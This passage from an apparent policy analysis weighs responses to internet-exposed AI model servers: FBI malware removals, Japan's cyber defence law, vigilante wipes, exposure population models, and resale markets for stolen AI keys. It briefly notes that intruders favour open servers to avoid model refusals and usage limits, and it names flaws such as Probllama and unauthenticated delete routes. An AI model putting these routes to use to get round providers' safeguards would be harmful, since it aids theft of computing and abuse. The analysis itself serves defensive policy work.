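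Resellers of AI access might recover even faster, since a new shop needs little more than a domain, proxy software and a supply of keys. A few weeks' interruption would still spare some victims a large bill. But the open servers would remain available to the next seller, so some people argue for acting on the servers directly.

### Deleting malware from strangers' computers

The FBI has announced two large operations that illustrate what a state can do to computers it does not own. In early 2021, hackers used newly discovered flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, to install web shells, which are small scripts that let an intruder send commands to a server from outside. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained at the end of March.

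The FBI obtained a warrant and removed the intruders' web shells. It copied each one as evidence, then sent a command through it that made the server delete only that file. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April. The FBI removed only one group's web shells. It did not look for other malware or patch the servers, so other intruders could still get in.

SecurityWeek points out that the FBI acted without the owners' knowledge. The FBI tried to tell them afterwards, emailing those with public email addresses and asking the internet providers of the rest to pass on the message.

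The legal basis was Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US rules of criminal procedure, which allows one judge to authorise remote searches of computers across the country in certain hacking investigations. Its main conditions, quoted in an FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department, are that the computers "have been damaged without authorization" and are in at least five judicial districts. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying but not deleting. The application in the Exchange case was for permission to search the servers and uninstall the web shells (Justice Department, 2021), which apparently treats deletion as a form of seizure.

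PlugX is malware that Chinese state-backed hackers used to spy on governments, businesses and dissidents. One version spreads through USB drives. Infected computers kept contacting a control server that the hackers had abandoned. The action against PlugX began in September 2023, when the French security company Sekoia took over that server's IP address for $7, which let it send commands to the infected computers.

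*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports connections from more than 2.5 million addresses over six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* treats the larger number as a count of infections, which is almost certainly too high because many computers change address. Aimé and Meslay also argue that leaving the malware alone was risky because anyone else could have bought the address it connected to just as cheaply.

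Sekoia found that it could either send PlugX a command to delete itself or send code that also cleaned any connected USB drives. Cleaning the drives could damage them or block access to legitimate files, according to Better World Technology's *French Authorities Initiate Major Operation to Eradicate PlugX Malware from Infected Systems*. Because of the legal difficulties, Sekoia let each country's authorities decide whether to act.

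French police, working with the Paris prosecutor's office, started the operation in July 2024. A little over a week later, SC Media reported that the operation had cleaned the systems of about a hundred organisations in six European countries. The FBI joined in August. The Justice Department said the FBI first tested the delete command and confirmed that it did not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. Courthouse News says the command makes PlugX remove its own files, stop running and delete itself.

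| | Exchange | PlugX in the United States | PlugX in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Warrant from a federal court in Texas | Nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania | French criminal investigation, with a separate decision by each country |
| Reach | Hundreds of servers | About 4,258 computers and networks | About a hundred organisations in the first days |
| What stayed behind | Unpatched flaws, any other malware | Infected USB drives | Infected USB drives |
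| Notice to owners | Afterwards, by email or through providers | Afterwards, through internet providers | In France, from the national cybersecurity agency |

None of these accounts mentions damage to a legitimate system. The delay in telling owners is a more realistic complaint. According to The Record, the court allowed the FBI to keep the PlugX operation secret until January 2025, so someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in August could have waited five months to learn of it. During that time, the owner might have reinfected the computer from a USB drive without knowing to look for malware.

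### Japan's active cyber defence law

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed two linked laws on "active cyber defence" that give police a general power to enter a computer that attackers are using, or are about to use, and make it harmless. For instance, police can stop or remove a program. They may do this only when it is urgently needed to prevent serious harm to people or property. They can also order the computer's administrator to act, which matters for a model server because the administrator can change the bind address without removing the models.

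The main safeguards concern who decides and what the government may read:

- An independent commission has to approve an intervention in advance. If there is no time, the police must notify it afterwards.
- Only specially designated officers can carry out an intervention, and they must consult the foreign minister before acting on a computer abroad.
- The Self-Defence Forces may take part only on the prime minister's orders, against highly organised attacks on important systems.
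- To find attackers, the government can collect data on communications that cross Japan's borders, but not on purely domestic ones. An automatic filter has to select technical details such as IP addresses and discard the content of messages.
- The commission reports to parliament on how the government uses these powers.

Under the laws, the power to intervene had to start within 18 months of May 2025 and the data collection within 30 months, so there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice. A model server that is directing an attack on a hospital might meet the test of urgent, serious harm, provided that the police could find it without the hospital's logs, but an idle one with no login would not.

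### Interventions without permission

Several people have changed strangers' machines without any legal authority, and their results are a warning.

BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, logged in to cameras, routers and similar devices with their factory passwords, as the Mirai malware did, and then wiped their storage, leaving many permanently unusable. Its anonymous author claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices to keep them out of criminals' hands, a number nobody has confirmed. The author also claimed responsibility when customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their connections and the company had to replace their modems. Those customers had not chosen the insecure settings and probably didn't know about them.

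Hajime, discovered in 2016, did much less damage. It spread through the same kinds of devices, blocked several ports that Mirai used, and left a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices in April 2017. Researchers found no code for attacks, but the author could send new code, including code for attacks, to all of the devices at any time. The protection disappeared whenever a device restarted.

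The Meow attack is the closest precedent for deleting models from exposed servers. In July 2020, an automated program began wiping databases that had no login and left the word "meow" where the data had been. It hit nearly 4,000 databases within days. It left no ransom note or explanation, so the idea that its author wanted to punish careless owners is only a guess.

Wiping an exposed database can protect the people whose records are in it, if nobody has copied them yet. But Meow also destroyed data that some owners may not have backed up, and a database restored with its old settings was exposed again. One early victim, UFO VPN, had already secured its database after a warning, then exposed the data again at another address.

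### Why a model server is different

The FBI deleted web shells and copies of PlugX that intruders had put on the machines. The owners had no use for these files, so the FBI could safely assume that they would want them gone. The owner of an exposed model server, however, installed the program and the models on purpose and may use them every day, and the only thing wrong is a network setting.

An outsider can't change that setting through Ollama's interface, which has routes for deleting models but none for changing the bind address, adding a login or closing the port. After a deletion, the server still accepts requests from anyone, including requests to download models. An intruder could therefore replace a deleted 4.9-gigabyte copy of Llama 3.1 in about seven minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

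Deleting everything on an exposed server would hardly delay an intruder who wanted to use a chatbot for free, and the owner could lose far more. A popular model is easy to download again, but a company may have spent weeks training its own version on its own documents, and some owners will have no backup. Owners who had put the most work into their servers would be hurt most, and it is hard to tell from outside which models are replaceable.

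Other servers are no easier to close from outside. On some vLLM servers, a stranger can pause the model without a key, but the pause ends when the owner restarts the program. Some old versions of Ollama have the Probllama flaw, which would let police take control of the machine and change its settings. But police would then be breaking into a computer through a weakness in a program the owner wants, which is a bigger step than sending malware a delete command through its own control channel. Changing the settings could also cut off an owner who depends on remote access.

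Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would probably not cover most open servers either, because an open port is not damage, which US law defines as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. A server on which an intruder has altered a model or installed a miner would be much more likely to count as damaged, and removing the intruder's additions would resemble the Exchange operation. But police would have to know which models the owner had created, and even a suspicious name such as `gpt-4o` may be the owner's choice. The server would also still be open afterwards, so an intruder could make the same changes again.

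### When intervention might be justified

Supporters of intervention can reply that more is at stake than the owner's property. If someone is using an open server to plan an attack on a hospital, the hospital has done nothing wrong and can't complain to the server's owner, because it can't see the server. The owner may be impossible to reach, especially on a home connection whose provider ignores reports. Losing some models is also a minor harm compared with a hospital losing its patient records. Supporters can also point out that the Exchange servers stayed vulnerable after the FBI's operation, yet few people would call the operation pointless for that reason.

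This is a serious argument, and it justifies some intervention in principle. Before anyone deletes a model or changes a setting, though, five conditions should be met:

1. There is evidence that attackers are using this particular server, and serious harm is likely soon.
2. The authorities have tried to reach the owner and have asked the hosting company or internet provider to block the port, as far as time allows.
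3. The action will actually interrupt the attack.
4. Tests on the same software show what else the action affects, and the owner can reverse it or get compensation.
5. A court or independent body approves the action beforehand, and the owner learns of it promptly.

The third condition is very hard to meet. After the Exchange operation, the intruders would have had to break in again to regain access, but an attacker who loses an open model server can switch to another. Closing a single server would help only if the attacker could not quickly replace it, perhaps because the server ran an unusually capable model. If the server is a gateway to paid models, the company that supplies them can cancel the key without accessing the server.

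The second condition rules out most of the remaining cases, because a provider can block a server within minutes, and the block destroys nothing and is easy to undo. This option fails only when the provider refuses or can't be reached. A court can usually compel a provider in its own country to act. When it can't because the provider is abroad, it generally has no authority over the server either.

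## How the measures change the total exposure

The number of exposed servers depends on how many owners expose one each day and how long those servers stay exposed. A single campaign can close thousands of servers without changing either, so the total then climbs back. A safer default usually takes longer to reduce the total but has a more lasting effect.

### A simple model

Suppose owners expose *a* new servers each day, and a fraction *r* of all exposed servers closes each day. If there are *N* servers, *rN* of them close daily. The total rises when that number is below *a*, falls when it is above, and settles where the two are equal:

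*N* = *a* / *r*

If 1% of the 23,000 persistent hosts in the SentinelLABS survey closed each day, 230 new servers a day would keep the total steady. A campaign that closed 30% of the hosts would leave 16,100. The next day, only 161 of those would close while 230 new ones appeared, so the total would start to rise again. Half of the reduction would be gone in about 69 days.

| Change | After 69 days | After a year | Settles at |
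|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign that closes 30% | 19,550 | 22,800 | 23,000 |
| New exposures halved for good | 17,250 | 11,800 | 11,500 |
| Closing rate doubled for good | 14,400 | 11,500 | 11,500 |
| Both lasting changes together | 10,100 | 5,750 | 5,750 |

Doubling the closing rate works faster than halving new exposures because it also removes existing servers sooner.

If a campaign every 90 days closed 30% of the exposed servers, the average would stay near 16,600. Later campaigns would probably do worse than the first, since the most willing owners would already have acted. Even for a first campaign, 30% is optimistic, given the earlier estimate of 7% for email. The starting total is also high, because probably only about 10,000 servers are open on any one day. Starting from 10,000 would reduce every number in the table proportionally.

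### What measured lifetimes change

Two of the earlier counts give a rough average lifetime for an exposed server. Censys found 21,100 Ollama hosts on one day in September 2025, while SentinelLABS recorded 175,108 over 293 days. If the daily number was roughly constant, about 154,000 hosts appeared during the survey, or 526 a day. Dividing 21,100 by 526 gives an average lifetime of 40 days, which means 2.5% of exposed hosts close each day. At that rate, half of a campaign's reduction in exposed servers is gone in 28 days.

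The estimate is 19 days if it is based on the 10,600 hosts that remained after Censys removed likely decoys. The SentinelLABS total probably includes decoys, so 40 days is the more consistent estimate. Both estimates are too short for real servers because home IP addresses change.

The time servers stay exposed also varies widely around the average. Fishbein's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes two exposed copies of Jan, a desktop AI program, that were offline a week later. Yet Rapid7's November scan found servers that still had markers left in June. The following example splits 10,000 servers into short-lived and long-lived groups. The long-lived share is based on the SentinelLABS survey, but the lifetimes are assumptions.

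| | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed on any one day | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Average time exposed | 5 days | 300 days |
| New servers each day | 500 | 25 |

The average lifetime of a new server is again 19 days, but most of the servers in a scan will stay exposed for months. A campaign that closes 30% of each group therefore prevents about 679,000 server-days of exposure, compared with 57,000 if every server lasted 19 days. Half of the gain among long-lived servers would remain after 208 days.

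How much prevention reduces the total also depends on which servers it stops from being exposed. A new default that stopped all the brief experiments would cut new exposures by 95% but the total by only 25%. Stopping the 25 long-lived servers that are newly exposed each day would eventually cut the total by 75%, though the first half of that decline would take 208 days.

The model also assumes a constant number of new exposures, which is doubtful. If exposed model servers multiplied as fast as the exposed AI tools that Censys (2026) counted, their number would double in about 13 months. A measure that halved the total would then leave it at today's level after 13 months, instead of double that.

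### Choosing which servers to close

An intruder who wants free computing needs a fast server that stays online. In the SentinelLABS survey, 5,000 hosts were singled out for capability and availability. They had 87% uptime, so about 4,350 of them were among the roughly 24,700 hosts visible on an average day. Closing those 4,350 would remove more computing power than closing the other 20,350 if each supplied at least 4.7 times as much as a typical other host.

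A gap of that size is plausible because a model server reads much of the model's data for every token it generates, and a top consumer graphics card reads its memory roughly ten times as fast as an ordinary PC does. But SentinelLABS chose the 5,000 partly for features such as tool calling, so it is unclear how many have such cards.

A campaign should therefore select servers by hardware. Ollama's list of loaded models shows how much graphics memory each one occupies, so the campaign can check this without sending a prompt. LeakIX found a model occupying 42 gigabytes on one open server. Fishbein found open copies of ComfyUI, an image generator, on machines with about 4.3 terabytes of graphics memory in total, equivalent to about 180 consumer cards with 24 gigabytes each. The whole scan covered only about 4,500 hosts running eleven programs, so a small number of machines can hold a lot of computing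 power.

How long a server stays online matters just as much. In the two-group example, closing 1,000 long-lived servers prevents 300,000 server-days of exposure, while closing all 2,500 short-lived ones prevents 12,500. A short list also makes letters and phone calls practical. Its main weakness is that decoys could take up many of the top places, because they often stay online for months and may imitate powerful machines.

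### If the main concern is leaked data

Losses from stolen computing grow with each day of exposure, but an intruder can copy a file in a single visit. The first malicious request reached Lenhard's decoys within five hours, so five days of exposure is ample time for a server's files to be copied. The 500 short-lived servers a day therefore matter far more for file theft than for stolen computing. Safer defaults rank higher against file theft because they take effect before the first visit. Notices that arrive weeks later rank lower, although closing the server still protects future prompts.

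The order of targets changes too. A small office computer connected to customer files matters more than a fast machine running a public model. Embedding models are one sign of a document search system. Servers running Ollama versions older than 0.17.1 also belong near the top because of Bleeding Llama, as do servers with privately trained models, which LeakIX warns that strangers can copy.

Some other AI programs may deserve attention before Ollama. Fishbein found that 95% of open ComfyUI hosts revealed past jobs, including users' content. About 24% of the hosts running LocalAI, another model server, forwarded requests to paid services using the owner's working keys. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, often stores passwords and keys in its projects. Censys found that the number of exposed Langflow copies had grown by 169% in nine months.

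### Where intruders go next

Closing a server protects its owner, but it protects third parties only if the intruder can't easily find a substitute. The easiest substitute is another open server. Over four weeks, 630 addresses tested or used a model on Lenhard's 14 decoys. They are only a sample of all intruders, but there are about 10,000 open Ollama servers, so closing half would hardly create a shortage. Intruders could also switch to servers running other programs. In Fishbein's scan, 59% of the llama.cpp hosts and 55% of the LocalAI hosts were open.

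Even if open servers became scarce, the alternatives would be cheap. In 2025, a typical commercial price for a small open-weight model was ten cents per million tokens. At that price, a day's output at 30 tokens per second costs 26 cents. Fishbein describes free accounts that allow about a million tokens a day on much larger models. Renting a consumer graphics card costs perhaps $10 a day.

Intruders who switch to a commercial service lose some privacy, because the provider can inspect their prompts. The provider can also close their accounts, and its model may refuse harmful requests. Fishbein gives exposed servers the top rating for avoiding refusals and usage limits, and calls them the most durable of five ways to get AI access without paying the provider in the usual way. But Fishbein does not compare them with rented GPUs or intruders' own hardware, which can run the same unrestricted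 models. Losing open servers would therefore mostly affect intruders with little money or skill.

Fishbein also underrates stolen keys. About 99.5% of the 647 keys in the study no longer worked, but they came from an archive of files submitted for malware checks, and many were old. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen resellers start using newly exposed keys within minutes.

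### The relay market

Many stolen keys end up with relay services, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", which pool accounts and keys and forward customers' requests to the companies that run the models. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, found access to Anthropic's models for up to 90% off the official price. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports similar discounts of 70 to 90%, compared with 40 to 60% at silver.inc.

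Much of the supply comes from sources other than exposed servers. Qian describes operators who collect free credits, share one subscription among several customers, or buy accounts opened with stolen credit cards. Willison (2026), summarising an earlier investigation by Lenhard, adds unprotected customer-support chatbots. Some operators may also sell their customers' prompts and the models' replies, but nobody has established how common this is.

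Relay customers do not always get the model they pay for. Qian cites an audit of 17 relay services in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, against about 84% for the official service. A hijacked Ollama server could supply a cheap substitute, but the audit does not show that any did. Closing small Ollama servers would therefore probably have little effect on relay prices, while closing open gateways to paid models would remove some of the access that the market sells.

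Qian argues that banning accounts achieves little because suppliers can replace them within hours. The population model suggests that bans still raise the operators' costs. Anthropic reported one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If each account lasted 20 days, the operators would need 1,000 new ones a day to replace those banned. If faster bans halved that lifetime, they would need 2,000. The low prices suggest that operators can afford the current rate of bans.

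Displacement could increase the financial damage if intruders switch to stolen keys. A hijacked home computer costs its owner a few dollars a day, while one victim described by Okta received a bill for $25,000. A few such intruders could therefore cause more financial loss than closing thousands of servers would save in electricity. This risk is a good reason to protect keys while closing servers, but a weak reason to leave servers open, because intruders content with a small model have much easier substitutes than theft.

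### Comparing the measures

An authentication gateway that stores keys for paid services has a similar drawback, because the keys attract thieves. The table lists this and the other main side effects.

| Measure | Who pays | Speed | Lasting effect | Side effects | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local binding or firewall | Owner | Minutes to an hour | Until somebody changes the setting | Loss of some remote access | Clear mechanism, no data on how many owners keep it |
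| Authentication gateway | Owner | An evening | As long as the owner maintains it | Stored keys attract thieves | Clear mechanism, poor data on use |
| Quotas and spending caps | Owner | About an hour | Limits losses but leaves the server exposed | Can cut off legitimate users | Simple arithmetic, no trials |
| Login required for remote access | Software maker, and users who must adapt | Months to years | Fewer new exposures | Breaks some working installations | Weak: open databases remained common after similar changes |
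| Closed ports on new rented machines | Hosting company | Immediate for new machines | Fewer new exposures | More support requests | No published measurement |
| Single notification campaign | Sender | Weeks | Fades as new servers appear | Mistrust, some complaints | Good trials on other systems, with mixed results |
| Permanent warning service | Sender and network operators | Weeks per server | Higher closing rate | Continuing staff costs | Same trials, none on model servers |
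| Quarantine of home connections | Internet provider and customer | Days | Higher closing rate if permanent | Household loses most internet access | One small randomised trial and one looser study |
| Blocking port 11434 | Internet provider | About a day | Until owners change port | Breaks some safe set-ups | No published measurement |
| Court orders and arrests | Companies and taxpayers | Months | Often only weeks | Sellers move elsewhere | Fair for attack services, poor for AI resale |
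| Remote deletion by police | Taxpayers | Months | Almost none while the server stays open | Possible loss of the owner's work | Worked on malware, untested on model servers |

Measures also work better in some combinations than in others. In the first example, halving new exposures would take about 92 days to bring the total from 23,000 down to 16,100. If a warning campaign closed 30% of the exposed servers at the same time, the total would drop to 16,100 immediately and keep falling towards 11,500 instead of climbing back. A software maker planning to change a default should therefore tell the people who run warning campaigns in advance, so that they can write to the owners of existing servers when the new version comes out.
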